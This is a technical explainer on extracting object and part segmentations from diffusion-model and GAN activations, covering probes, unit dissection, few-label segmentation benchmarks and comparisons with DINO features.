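# Reading object and part segmentations from diffusion model features, and how their units compare with those of GANs

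## Diffusion models, GAN generators and what it means for a unit to encode an object

Diffusion models and generative adversarial networks (GANs) are neural networks that learn to produce new images from example pictures, without anyone marking where the objects are. Yet when such a network works on a picture of a bedroom, the numbers passing through its layers contain a fairly good outline of the bed, which researchers have found ways to extract. Giving every pixel a label such as "bed", "lamp" or "wall" is called segmentation. Extracting a good segmentation from a model's internals does not show that any single component stands for "bed" on its own, although the two findings are easy to confuse.

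### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model learns to undo damage. The training procedure takes a clean picture x_0, mixes random noise into it, and has the network predict which noise went in. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, the paper that first got high-quality images out of the approach, used this mixing rule:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

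Here ε is Gaussian noise, with one random value for each colour channel of each pixel. The timestep t runs from 1 to T and sets the amount of noise through ᾱ_t, which starts close to 1 and shrinks towards 0 as t increases. ᾱ_t is the product of α_1 to α_t, where each α_s = 1 − β_s and β_1 to β_T are small, fixed variances.

Ho and colleagues set T to 1000 and increased β linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. At t = 50, the picture has a weight of about 0.985 and the noise 0.17, so a viewer would see a slightly grainy photograph. The two weights are nearly equal at t = 250 (0.72 and 0.69). By t = 500 the picture's weight has fallen to 0.28, against 0.96 for the noise, and at t = 1000 it is about 0.006, so the picture is effectively gone. Anyone who wants to read objects from the network's activations has to choose a timestep, and that choice determines how much of the picture remains in the network's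 input.

Each training step samples an image, a timestep and noise, builds x_t by the rule above, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between the true noise ε and the network's prediction ε_θ(x_t, t). This objective uses no labels. The underlying theory prescribes a different weighting of the timesteps, but Ho and colleagues got better images by dropping it. Without that weighting, the loss gives relatively less weight to images with very little noise and more to the noisier ones, which are harder to denoise.

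To generate, the program starts from pure noise x_T and walks back down the timesteps:

x_(t−1) = (1/√α_t) · (x_t − (1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) + σ_t · z

Each step subtracts a scaled version of the predicted noise, and every step except the last also adds a little fresh noise z, scaled by σ_t. With T = 1000, generating one image takes a thousand passes through the same network, though later samplers use far fewer.

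The denoising network is usually a U-Net, a design introduced in *U-Net* (Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox, 2015). Its encoder repeatedly halves the image's resolution while increasing the number of channels, down to a small grid called the bottleneck. The decoder then restores full resolution. Skip connections copy the encoder's maps to the decoder at the matching resolution, so fine detail does not have to pass through the bottleneck. Ronneberger and colleagues designed the network to segment cells in microscope images using a few dozen annotated examples. The architecture was therefore good at locating things before anyone used it for denoising, although a denoiser is trained without segmentation masks.

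Ho and colleagues use the same weights at every timestep and give the network t as an extra input, encoded as sine and cosine values. A channel therefore has the same weights at t = 50 and t = 500 but works on very different inputs, so it may not respond to the same thing at both timesteps.

*Diffusion Models and Representation Learning* (Fuest, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes two of the main changes in newer diffusion models. Latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, run the process on a compressed version of the image and expand the result at the end. Diffusion transformers replace the U-Net with a stack of transformer layers that treat the image as a sequence of patches. Both keep the same noising rule.

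### How a GAN generator makes one, and why photographs are a problem for it

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, train two networks against each other. The generator G turns a vector z of random numbers into a picture. The discriminator D looks at a picture and outputs the probability that it came from the training set. They play a game over a single quantity:

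min over G, max over D, of E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

In a GAN, the discriminator D learns to tell real images from generated ones, while the generator G learns to make D fail. "Generative Adversarial Nets" compares D to police and G to counterfeiters. After training, only G is needed to make images, and it makes each one in a single forward pass.

In the Progressive GAN of Karras, Aila and colleagues (*Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*, 2017), such a pass starts from 512 random numbers. The first layer turns them into a 4×4 grid with 512 channels, and each later stage doubles the side of the grid, to 8×8, 16×16 and so on up to 1024×1024. The channel count stays at 512 up to 32×32 and then falls, reaching 16 at the largest size. A last layer turns those 16 channels into red, green and blue. The network is roughly a decoder without an encoder,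 since everything in the picture comes from the 512 numbers.

The most important difference here is the input. A denoiser takes an image, so it can be given a real photograph directly. In *Label-Efficient Semantic Segmentation with Diffusion Models*, Baranchuk, Rubachev and colleagues (2021) take a photograph, add noise by the rule above, run the U-Net once and keep the activations. If a person has outlined the objects in that photograph, the outlines and the activations correspond to the same pixels.

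A GAN generator takes a random vector as input, so it cannot be given a photograph directly. GANs also come without a mapping from an image back to its random vector, as Creswell and Bharath (2018) point out in *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network*, so one has to search for a vector whose output resembles the photograph. This search is called GAN inversion, and Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021) survey the sizeable literature on it in *GAN Inversion*. When the reconstruction is imperfect, the activations belong to a picture that only looks like the annotated one. The alternative is to use generated pictures and have a separate segmentation network outline the objects in them. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) did this with Progressive GANs in *GAN Dissection*, but the approach inherits the segmenter's mistakes. With either method, a number from a GAN and a number from a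 diffusion model will often be based on different pictures and different outlines.

### Units, masks, IoU and probes

A unit is one channel of a layer, and its activation map is the grid of values that the channel takes across the image. A layer with 512 channels on a 16×16 grid has 512 units, each with a map of 256 values. The same values can also be grouped by position, giving a vector of 512 values at each of the 256 positions. Researchers use the maps to study single units and the vectors for decoding.

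A segmentation mask marks which pixels belong to a given class. To compare a unit with a mask, researchers enlarge the unit's activation map to the size of the image and apply a threshold, so that every pixel is either on or off. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU). Suppose a chair covers 100 pixels, the thresholded map covers 80, and 60 of those lie on the chair. The union is 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 pixels, so the IoU is 60/120 = 0.5, even though three quarters of the map's "on" pixels lie on the chair. Some papers instead report the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two areas. For the same chair, it is 120/180, or about 0.67.

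Mean IoU (mIoU) is the average of the IoU over all classes. Researchers usually add up the pixel counts over the whole dataset before dividing, and *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (2023) notes that this biases the score towards large objects. A method that finds big beds but misses small ones can therefore get a misleadingly high score.

A linear probe tests what can easily be read from a layer's activation vectors. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, define it as softmax(Wh + b), where h is the activation vector and the softmax turns the scores into class probabilities. Only W and b are trained, while the network stays frozen. For segmentation, h is the vector at one position, and W has one row of weights per class, the same at every position. The probe's score map for "chair" is therefore a weighted sum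 of all the activation maps in the layer.

### Four things that "the model encodes chairs" can mean

Someone who writes this sentence may be claiming any of the following:

1. The activations contain the information where the chairs are.
2. The location of the chairs is linearly decodable, meaning that some weighted sum of units gives it.
3. Single units track chairs, and little else.
4. Those units cause chairs to appear in the output.

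A generator's layers almost trivially contain information about the objects in its image. Bau and colleagues argue in *GAN Dissection* that each layer must contain whatever is needed to deduce which objects are visible, because all later layers work from its activations. How the layer encodes this information is an open question. In a U-Net, skip connections carry detail around the bottleneck, so no single layer needs to hold everything. We can test whether the information is present by scoring an arbitrarily powerful decoder on images it has not seen, but raw pixels would pass this test too. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file in hexadecimal code. The printout holds at least as much information about the lion, but nobody could read it quickly enough to react to the danger.

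Linear decodability calls for a linear probe, held-out images, and a control. The control matters because a layer with hundreds of channels gives a probe a lot to work with even if training put nothing useful there. In a small digit-recognition network, Alain and Bengio saw the probe's error fall from 8% to 2% merely by passing the images through layers with random, untrained weights. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, ran the control on Stable Diffusion. Their probes separated the most eye-catching object from its background with an average Dice coefficient of 0.85 at the last denoising step. On a copy of the model with random weights the best probe reached 0.30. Most of the 0.85 is therefore the work of training. (The reference masks came from another network, so it measures agreement with that network rather than with people.)

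Testing the claim about single units requires thresholding each unit's map and computing its IoU with every class. This method is called dissection, and Bau and colleagues extended it from image classifiers to GAN generators. A probe cannot replace it, because a probe can combine all the channels. Masks from attention maps cannot replace it either, because those maps are weights that link image positions to prompt words or to each other, not units.

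Probes and IoU scores can't show that units cause a network to generate chairs. That takes an intervention, such as setting the units to zero to see whether the chairs disappear, or activating them elsewhere to see whether chairs appear. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) treats the gap between what a probe can find and what the network uses as a main limitation of probing, and the studies it reviews had mixed results on whether networks use what probes find. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions must then confirm.

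However, the causal claim can be true even if the claim about single units is false. Chen and colleagues edited activations in Stable Diffusion until their probe's output matched a mask with the object shifted by 90 to 120 pixels, then let denoising continue. The object in the finished image tended to move too. The median Dice coefficient between the shifted mask and the new object was 0.69, against a baseline of 0.46. This is decent evidence that the model uses the representation the probe found. But the edit could change every channel in the layer, so the result does not show whether any one channel matters much by itself. Edits late in denoising could also no longer move the object effectively, so someone who zeroes a unit at the wrong timesteps may find no effect and wrongly conclude that the unit does nothing.

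### Rotating four channels

A toy example shows exactly how decoding differs from reading single units. A layer has four channels, and the images contain four classes, each covering a quarter of the pixels. At first, each class has its own channel, which is 1 on that class and 0 elsewhere. The 4×4 Hadamard matrix has rows (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1). Multiplying the four values at each pixel by this matrix divided by 2 rotates them, which preserves lengths and angles between vectors.

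| Class of the pixel | Four channels before | Four channels after |
|---|---|---|
| chair | 1, 0, 0, 0 | ½, ½, ½, ½ |
| table | 0, 1, 0, 0 | ½, −½, ½, −½ |
| lamp | 0, 0, 1, 0 | ½, ½, −½, −½ |
| wall | 0, 0, 0, 1 | ½, −½, −½, ½ |

Before the rotation, each channel matches its class with an IoU of 1. Afterwards, the first channel is ½ everywhere, so a threshold selects either every pixel or none, and its best IoU is 0.25. The second channel is positive on chairs and lamps. With 100 pixels per class, its mask contains all 100 chair pixels and all 100 lamp pixels, so its IoU with the chair mask is 100/200, or 0.5. The other two channels also separate the classes into two pairs, so their best IoU is 0.5 too. Selecting the pixels below a threshold instead of those above it gives the same best IoUs.

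A linear probe segments the images perfectly, with an mIoU of 1, both before and after the rotation. Half the sum of the four rotated channels is 1 on chairs and 0 on everything else, and the other rows of the matrix recover the other classes in the same way.

The rotation also changes the effect of interventions. Suppose the next layer first undoes the rotation and then proceeds as before, so that the network's output is unchanged. In the original layer, setting the chair channel to zero removes the chairs and affects nothing else. In the rotated layer, setting the second channel to zero has a modest effect on all four classes. After the next layer undoes the rotation, a chair pixel has a value of ¾ for chair and plus or minus ¼ for each of the other three classes. Table, lamp and wall pixels change in the same way.

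Both versions of the toy layer get the same segmentation score, so we can't infer anything about single units from a high score on a layer's features alone, however few labels it took.

Real networks could resemble either version. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) tested the rotation on AlexNet, an image classifier, trained here to recognise scenes. It counted the distinct visual concepts matched by at least one of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, using a lenient IoU threshold of 0.04. A random rotation of the layer cut the count by 80%, although later layers could undo the rotation exactly and lose no accuracy. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), the longer journal version, adds that the later layers can also learn to work with rotated input, since retraining them helped about as much with the rotation as without it.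 In this classifier, at least, single units were more meaningful than random mixtures of units, contrary to an older view.

Training might favour the channels over other directions because many layers apply a nonlinear function to each channel separately, for example one that sets negative values to zero. If the coordinates were rotated, the function would no longer act on each one separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call such a layer's coordinate system a privileged basis. In layers without one, a concept may lie along any direction. A privileged basis makes it possible for a unit to carry a single concept but does not guarantee it. Units that respond to several unrelated things are common, which is why researchers train sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks used to find cleaner directions than the channels provide.

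## Segmenting images from diffusion activations with a few labelled examples

A classifier that mixes channels segments the toy layer perfectly, with or without the rotation. In 2021 Baranchuk and colleagues applied this approach to real diffusion models, using 20 to 40 hand-labelled photographs to train classifiers that mix thousands of channels. Better feature extractors now exist for this task, but much of the later work on diffusion features builds on their method or corrects it.

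### The 2021 recipe

The method needs a diffusion model trained on many unlabelled pictures of one kind, such as bedrooms or horses, and a few pictures of that kind in which a person has labelled every pixel with a class. Bedrooms have 28 fine-grained classes, including the headboard and the curtain rod, and faces have 34, including the tear duct. The model is a U-Net that works directly on the pixels of 256×256 images, and its weights stay frozen.

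1. Add noise to the photograph at timestep 50, by the mixing rule given earlier, and run the U-Net once. Do the same from the clean photograph at timesteps 150 and 250.
2. From each run, keep the activations of five of the 18 decoder blocks: numbers 5, 6, 7, 8 and 12, counting up from the bottleneck.
3. Enlarge every activation map to 256×256 by bilinear interpolation and stack the maps. Each run yields 2,816 channels, so three runs give every pixel 8,448 numbers.
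4. Train ten small neural classifiers, independently of each other, to predict a pixel's class from its 8,448 numbers. Each has two hidden layers, with 128 and 32 neurons, or 256 and 128 if there are 30 classes or more.
5. For a new photograph, repeat the first three steps, let all ten classifiers label each pixel, and take the majority vote.

The classifiers label each pixel using only the activations at that pixel. Any information about its surroundings, such as whether a patch of white cloth is on a bed or at a window, must therefore already be in those activations. Making the classifiers twice as wide or twice as deep changed the bedroom score by only 0.1 points.

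Memory is the main practical constraint. Twenty labelled faces contain 20 × 65,536 = 1,310,720 pixels. At 8,448 numbers per pixel and four bytes per number, they take up about 44 GB, and forty bedrooms need twice as much. One way to reduce this is to train on a random sample of pixels that includes at least one from every labelled region.

A million training vectors also provide less information than a million independent examples would, because neighbouring pixels are nearly identical and forty bedrooms contain only a few dozen beds.

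### Where in the network the objects show up

Baranchuk and colleagues chose blocks and timesteps by training a separate classifier for each combination on 20 labelled images and testing it on 20 others. Blocks in the middle of the decoder did best at every timestep. Small timesteps generally worked better than large ones, and features from the noisiest inputs were of little use.

The best block and timestep depend on the size of the object. As the noise decreases, scores for large classes start to rise before those for small ones. Deep blocks, close to the bottleneck, work better for large objects, and shallow blocks work better for small ones. The same pattern appeared without labels when the researchers grouped the pixels of a face into five clusters by their activations. Block 6 gave coarse regions, and block 12 separated finer parts of the face. At timestep 800, the clusters had little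 to do with the image.

They then used the same five blocks and three timesteps for every dataset. Tuning these for each dataset might have raised the scores a little, but with test sets this small it would have made the scores harder to trust.

### Scores with 10 to 40 labelled images

The table gives the mIoU in percent, averaged over five random splits of the data. The number in each dataset's name is its number of classes.

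| | Bedroom-28 | FFHQ-34 (faces) | Cat-15 | Horse-21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled training images | 40 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Diffusion recipe | 49.4 | 59.1 | 53.7 | 65.0 |
| MAE | 45.0 | 58.8 | 52.4 | 63.4 |
| SwAV | 42.4 | 56.9 | 45.1 | 54.0 |
| DatasetDDPM | 47.9 | 56.0 | 47.6 | 60.8 |
| DatasetGAN | 31.3 | 57.0 | 36.5 | 45.4 |
| GAN encoder | 22.4 | 53.9 | 32.0 | 26.7 |
| GAN inversion | 13.9 | 51.7 | 21.4 | 17.7 |

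MAE and SwAV are self-supervised encoders, which learn features from unlabelled images. MAE learns by filling in missing patches, and SwAV learns by assigning different crops of an image to the same cluster. Both were trained on the same unlabelled images as the diffusion model, so the comparison is fair in terms of training data.

The diffusion recipe clearly outperforms MAE on bedrooms. On faces and cats, the gaps of 0.3 and 1.3 points are smaller than the variation between splits (1.4 and 3.3 points for the diffusion recipe), so I would call both results ties, as the paper does in its bolding.

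The test sets are also small, at 20 or 30 images each. Diffusion features beat MAE on two larger tests too, scoring 34.6 against 31.7 on 650 bedroom images from ADE20K and 59.9 against 57.8 on 500 celebrity faces.

Scores fall as the number of labelled images decreases, slowly at first. On bedrooms, the score is 46.2 with twenty labelled images and 38.2 with ten, which is still higher than DatasetGAN's score with forty. On horses, the score with ten labelled images is 56.9.

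### Worse features or worse pictures?

The scores in the GAN rows are low partly because a GAN can be applied to photographs only indirectly, through inversion or synthetic pictures. They therefore don't show that a GAN's activations contain less about bedrooms than a diffusion model's.

Inversion scores tolerably on faces (51.7) but very low on bedrooms and horses, where it struggles even to reconstruct the photograph. The low scores on those two categories mostly reflect poor reconstruction.

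Zhang, Ling and colleagues (2021) avoided inversion in *DatasetGAN*. The diffusion method takes its classifiers from that paper. They generated a few pictures with StyleGAN, a GAN generator in which the random vector sets the scale and offset of each layer's channels, and had one annotator label them in detail: 16 cars, 16 heads, 30 birds, 30 cats and 40 bedrooms. They enlarged and stacked StyleGAN's activation maps to get 5,056 numbers per pixel, then trained ten voting classifiers on these numbers. The classifiers labelled 10,000 newly generated pictures, and the researchers threw out the tenth on which the classifiers disagreed most. Finally, they trained an ordinary segmentation network, DeepLabV3, on the rest and used only this network to process photographs.

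The method is attractive because it saves labour. Labelling the examples took about five hours per dataset, whereas labelling 10,000 pictures by hand would take an estimated 3,200 hours.

DatasetDDPM is the same pipeline with a diffusion model in place of the GAN, which makes it the fairer opponent. It wins by 16.6 points on bedrooms and loses by one on faces, where GANs make very convincing pictures. That pattern suggests that image quality matters a great deal. Baranchuk and colleagues themselves put DatasetDDPM's lead down to better synthetic pictures. They then tested the diffusion recipe on labelled GAN pictures in place of labelled photographs:

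| | Bedroom-28 | Cat-15 | Horse-21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DatasetGAN | 31.3 | 36.5 | 45.4 |
| Diffusion recipe, labelled GAN pictures | 43.3 | 41.1 | 60.0 |
| Diffusion recipe, labelled photographs | 49.4 | 53.7 | 65.0 |

On bedrooms, training the diffusion method on GAN images instead of photographs cuts its lead from 18.1 points to 12.0. On cats, the lead falls from 17.2 points to 4.6, so most of it came from training on photographs.

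Baranchuk and colleagues attribute the remainder to better features, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the numbers alone. DatasetGAN still has to train DeepLabV3 on thousands of GAN pictures with machine-made labels, then apply it to photographs. The diffusion method takes activations directly from the test photographs, using a U-Net trained on photographs. A cleaner test would score both sets of activations on held-out, hand-labelled GAN pictures, which both methods could segment directly from their activations. This test would still compare whole layers, so it wouldn't show how cleanly single units represent objects.

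### Which activations to take from a newer model

The block numbers in the 2021 recipe refer to one particular U-Net. Stable Diffusion and its larger successor SDXL have transformer modules inside the U-Net, which provide many more places to read activations from. In *Not All Diffusion Model Activations Have Been Evaluated as Discriminative Features*, Meng, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that SDXL scored lower than Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Horse-21 (53.0 versus 59.4) when they read activations only between modules, as earlier work had done. With better-chosen activations, SDXL scored higher (62.7 versus 60.2).

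SDXL has 279 candidate activations. The researchers first looked at pictures of them and discarded the types with visible defects. Noise from the diffusion process affects activations throughout the encoder, clears up in the first half of the decoder, and returns in the second half. Another defect is that self-attention queries and keys, the vectors that determine how much each image position attends to the others, are similar at neighbouring positions even across an object's edge. The researchers then tested each of the remaining 63 candidates with pixel classifiers.

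A layer's position affects its score even among layers of the same resolution. At the start of SDXL's decoder, the output of the first convolutional module scores 53.5 on horses and 38.5 on bedrooms. Six transformer blocks later, on the same grid, the scores are 58.7 and 45.3. By the end of the next resolution, they drop to 27.6 and 19.8. A user of SDXL could therefore start with the outputs of the sixth and eighth transformer blocks in the decoder's first module, and add activations from the first transformer block at the next resolution for detail. Choosing layers by their scores on horses alone gained 0.4 points on horses but lost 2.1 on bedrooms, so a user may want to check the choice on more than one kind of scene.

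None of this raised SDXL alone above the older, horse-only model's score of 65.0. Meng and colleagues reached 66.3 by combining activations from three models and adding attention maps. They attribute the older model's strength to its being trained only on horses and working on pixels instead of compressed images. They were unsure whether their findings apply to diffusion transformers.

### How much noise to add

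The 2021 method uses one fixed draw of noise for all images. Drawing fresh noise at every training step and at test time barely changed the scores (48.9 against 49.3 on bedrooms). But both versions add noise, so the comparison would miss any drop in score that every draw causes equally.

*CleanDIFT* (Stracke, Baumann and colleagues, 2024) found that adding noise to an image does damage its activations. When Stable Diffusion was given pure noise, the resulting activations accounted for a substantial part of the variation in the activations of a noised photograph, even at timestep 261. Feeding in a clean photograph with the timestep set for a noisy one gave worse results in the paper's matching tests. The paper instead fine-tunes a copy of the network on clean images until its activations, passed through small adapter networks, match those of the original at all timesteps. This takes 400 training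 steps, about half an hour on one A100 GPU. The copy needs no timestep, and in linear probes on PASCAL VOC it beat the original at the original's best timestep, around 100.

The best noise level was lower still for chest X-rays. In *Robust semi-supervised segmentation with timestep ensembling diffusion models*, Rosnati, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) trained a diffusion model on 108,000 unlabelled X-rays, then trained classifiers on 1 to 197 others with labelled lungs. They tested on X-rays from the labelled collection and from two other collections, NIH and Montgomery. With very few labels, a classifier that used only timestep 1 beat the original method on both NIH and Montgomery.

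They also changed how the timesteps combine. The original recipe stacks all timesteps into one long vector. Their version trains a single classifier that takes one timestep at a time, runs it on eight timesteps from 1 to 800, and averages the eight predictions. These are the Dice scores with one labelled X-ray:

| | Same collection | NIH | Montgomery |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net trained from scratch | 84.4 | 68.5 | 77.1 |
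| Original recipe | 90.8 | 63.3 | 79.3 |
| Original recipe, eight timesteps stacked | 93.7 | 70.3 | 80.7 |
| Shared classifier, eight timesteps averaged | 93.1 | 80.3 | 90.5 |

Stacking scores slightly higher on the collection that supplied the labelled image and about ten points lower on the others. Rosnati and colleagues suspect that the long vector gives the classifier too many ways to fit one image. The NIH column is striking because the diffusion model had already trained on unlabelled X-rays from the same source, yet the original method still did worse than a network trained from scratch.

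### Other medical images

Medical labels are expensive because only specialists can draw them, so researchers tried the recipe early on medical images, with mixed results. In *Label-efficient Multi-organ Segmentation Method with Diffusion Model*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) applied it to CT scans with 13 organs and compared it with fine-tuning the U-Net's decoder. With four labelled slices, the frozen recipe had a mean Dice score of 44.5 and fine-tuning 51.8. With 39 slices, the scores were 60.8 and 71.6, while nnU-Net, a standard medical segmentation system without diffusion pretraining, scored 58.7. With all 3,879 slices, nnU-Net scored 87.4 and fine-tuning 86.9. The researchers report no score for the frozen recipe at 388 slices, where its features would fill roughly 860 GB.

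Sauvalle and Salzmann (2024), in *Hybrid diffusion models*, compared the diffusion recipe with SegFormer, a segmentation network with an encoder pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs. Both got 20 labelled images. On faces, the diffusion recipe scored 54.4 and SegFormer 46.5. The two tied on one set of skin images, and SegFormer scored about four to five points higher on another and on two sets of chest X-rays. However, the diffusion models were at a disadvantage because they were a quarter of the usual size and had shorter training. For the X-rays, they also had only 566 unlabelled images to learn from, compared with 30,000 for faces. Training a diffusion model on a few hundred unlabelled scans probably won't help much.

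### Common failures

Speckled masks usually mean the features are noisy. The timestep may be too high, or the activations may come from the last part of the decoder. Stable Diffusion's masks are speckled even at its best timestep, but the copy of the model that Stracke and colleagues made for clean images removes much of the speckle.

A method can fail on small classes and still have a good average score. With four labelled CT slices, the frozen recipe tested by Huang and colleagues scored about 85 on the liver but below 1 on both adrenal glands. Scores for each class reveal such failures, and using a shallower decoder block may help. Sometimes the problem comes from the labelled images. Huang and colleagues had to check by hand that their four slices contained every organ. In Zhang and colleagues' bird images, the legs were mostly blurred or invisible, so the synthetic dataset had hardly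 any leg labels and the final network did poorly on legs.

A result can also depend on which images are labelled. With ten labelled cats, the score of 42.0 had a spread of 4.8 points across splits, so a two-point improvement on a single split of that size is very weak evidence of a better method. Failures on images from a different scanner or hospital are harder to notice, because test images from the same collection as the labelled ones won't reveal them.

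### Against DINOv2 and DINOv3

In 2024, Fuest and colleagues expected diffusion models to become increasingly competitive with the best methods of learning image features. Diffusion models are still well behind those methods at segmenting ordinary photographs. The main competing models are the DINO models, which are transformers trained without labels to produce matching outputs for different crops of the same image.

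Ji, Martens and Lucey ran linear probes on diffusion transformers of up to 675 million parameters in *Should We Skip Diffusion?* (2026). The best scores were 30.0 mIoU on ADE20K, which has 150 classes, and 63.1 on VOC. Combining several blocks helped, as it did in 2021. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 49.5 and 83.1 for a linear probe on DINOv2, and *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026) reports 47.5 on ADE20K even for a much smaller DINOv2 model. The diffusion transformers were trained only on ImageNet, at low resolution, while DINOv2 was trained on far more images, so these scores rank the available models but don't show which way of training is better.

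Diffusion features still score lower than DINOv3 features when the readouts are larger. The pooled features of Meng and colleagues reach 45.7 on ADE20K, while a frozen DINOv3 reaches 63.0 with a large decoder trained on some additional labelled data.

Diffusion features do better than DINOv2 features at matching parts between pictures, such as the left ear of one cat with the left ear of another. In tests by Stracke and colleagues, the clean-image features matched 61.4% of points correctly, compared with 55.6% for DINOv2 and 64.8% for a method that combines the two kinds of features. DINOv2 was much better at estimating depth. The two kinds of features seem partly complementary, so diffusion features may still be worth adding where fine parts matter. None of these comparisons repeats the 2021 benchmarks with their few dozen labels, and the ranking could be different on those.

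Much of the recent work with few labels has moved to DINOv3 but keeps the same general method. *SegDINO* (2025) takes activations from several layers of a frozen DINOv3, enlarges them to a common size, stacks them and trains a light decoder on them. *DINO-KNN* (2026) skips the training and copies labels from the most similar patches in a few reference images. For medical images, *Exploiting DINOv3-Based Self-Supervised Features for Robust Few-Shot Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) proposes altering the features instead of the labelled images, because altering an image hardly changes its DINOv3 features. Diffusion models are still used for segmentation without any labels, as in *Diffuse2Seg* (2026).

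For a new project on natural photographs, a frozen DINOv3 is the sensible first choice. Its advantage may not extend to unusual images. On steel surfaces and rubber rings, *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026) found little difference between frozen DINOv3 and ordinary ImageNet pretraining, and DINOv3 performed better only after full fine-tuning. The readout also matters. In *DINO-MVR* (2026), which segments medical images, replacing a small nonlinear classifier with a linear one reduced performance more than any other change.

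People who want to study the diffusion model itself will still read its own activations, and they should check how it was trained. Ji and colleagues started from a transformer design whose training normally includes a term that pulls its features towards those of a pretrained visual encoder. They left this term out. With it, a high segmentation score would be partly due to the encoder.

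## Checking whether a linear readout is enough

The best-known results with few labels come from Baranchuk and colleagues, who read the activations with neural classifiers that had two hidden layers. These results do not show that diffusion models encode objects linearly, because such classifiers can use relationships that no weighted sum captures. For example, if a pixel belonged to a lamp exactly when two channels had opposite signs, a network with a hidden layer could learn that rule, but a linear probe could not, however many labelled pixels it was trained on.

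If a threshold on one unit picks out chairs, a linear probe can do the same by giving every other unit a weight of zero. So if a well-trained linear probe fails on a class, no single unit in that layer picks out the class cleanly. A successful probe doesn't show that such a unit exists, since the rotated toy layer had perfect linear readouts but no clean units.

### Two readouts on the same activations

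The test trains a linear probe and a classifier with an added hidden layer on the same activations, labels and images. The gap between their scores on held-out images estimates how much a linear readout misses.

The linear and nonlinear classifiers should both see one position at a time. Otherwise, the nonlinear one may score higher because it uses information from neighbouring positions. Each also needs its own tuning. For linear probes, *DINOv3* normalises the features and tries three learning rates and two strengths of weight decay, and a nonlinear readout should be tuned at least as carefully.

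When a nonlinear readout does worse than a linear one, the comparison is suspect, because the nonlinear readout could have learned something very close to the linear solution. *From Edges to Depth* (Sanghavi, 2026) probed an image classifier for the depth of each patch. A linear probe with 769 parameters had a mean error of 0.0875, and a nonlinear one with 197,000 parameters had 0.0920. Sanghavi concludes that the larger probe overfits and that depth is linearly encoded. But overfitting alone would explain the larger probe's higher error, and it could hide a nonlinear component in how depth is encoded.

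Controls repeat the test with other inputs:

| Input to the probe | What a high score would mean |
|---|---|
| The same network with random weights | The architecture and the number of channels are enough |
| Raw pixels, or the compressed image a latent diffusion model works on | The classes were readable before the network processed them |
| The position in the image only | Objects tend to appear in the same places |
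| Random noise with each channel's mean and spread | The score comes from class frequencies or the set-up |

An untrained GAN generator is an awkward control, since its pictures contain no beds to label. The finished picture's pixels are easier to use.

Another control trains the same probes on random labels. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), which studies language models, gives each word form a random class and subtracts a probe's accuracy on these classes from its accuracy on the real ones. The difference, called selectivity, penalises a probe for its ability to memorise. Photographs have no obvious equivalent of a word form, but a segmentation version might group patches by colour and give each group a random class.

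### Linear and nonlinear readouts of GANs

Xu and Zheng (2021), in *Linear Semantics in Generative Adversarial Networks*, made this comparison on Progressive GAN, StyleGAN and its successor StyleGAN2. Their linear semantic extractor computes:

S = Σ_i upsample(T_i · x_i)

Here x_i holds the activation maps of layer i, and T_i is a matrix with one row per class and one column per channel. The sum covers every layer except the last, which outputs the picture. S gives each pixel a score for each class, and the pixel's label is the class with the highest score.

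Enlarging a map by interpolation only takes weighted averages of nearby values, so enlarging it before or after multiplying by T_i gives the same result. The whole extractor is therefore one linear probe on the stacked, enlarged maps. For StyleGAN2's faces, the probe has one weight for each pairing of 5,568 channels with 15 classes, or 83,520 weights.

For each generator, the researchers trained the linear extractor on 51,200 generated pictures and tested it on 10,000 others. Existing segmentation networks supplied the labels. The researchers also trained two nonlinear extractors. One passes each layer's maps through three convolutional layers before adding up the results, and the other merges the maps gradually from coarse to fine. The table shows mIoU in percent, with the linear extractor's shortfall relative to the best score in the row in the last column.

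| Generator and pictures | Linear | Nonlinear, layer by layer | Nonlinear, coarse to fine | Relative shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN, faces | 65.5 | 66.5 | 65.9 | 1.6% |
| Progressive GAN, bedrooms | 33.2 | 34.3 | 30.7 | 3.2% |
| Progressive GAN, churches | 51.3 | 53.0 | 49.5 | 3.2% |
| StyleGAN, faces | 69.1 | 70.5 | 70.1 | 1.9% |
| StyleGAN, bedrooms | 39.9 | 43.3 | 38.9 | 7.8% |
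| StyleGAN, churches | 35.4 | 37.8 | 34.0 | 6.3% |
| StyleGAN2, faces | 79.7 | 81.0 | 80.2 | 1.7% |
| StyleGAN2, bedrooms | 53.9 | 55.8 | 52.1 | 3.4% |
| StyleGAN2, churches | 37.7 | 38.7 | 35.3 | 2.6% |

The linear extractor comes within 3.5% of the best score in seven cases and within 8% in the other two. These scores are averages, and the gaps are larger on small objects. In StyleGAN's bedrooms, the linear extractor scores 88.8 on beds and the layer-by-layer extractor scores 89.9, but they score 18.2 and 27.8 on fans, and 11.0 and 24.1 on lights. On earrings in StyleGAN2's faces, they score 22.8 and 34.0.

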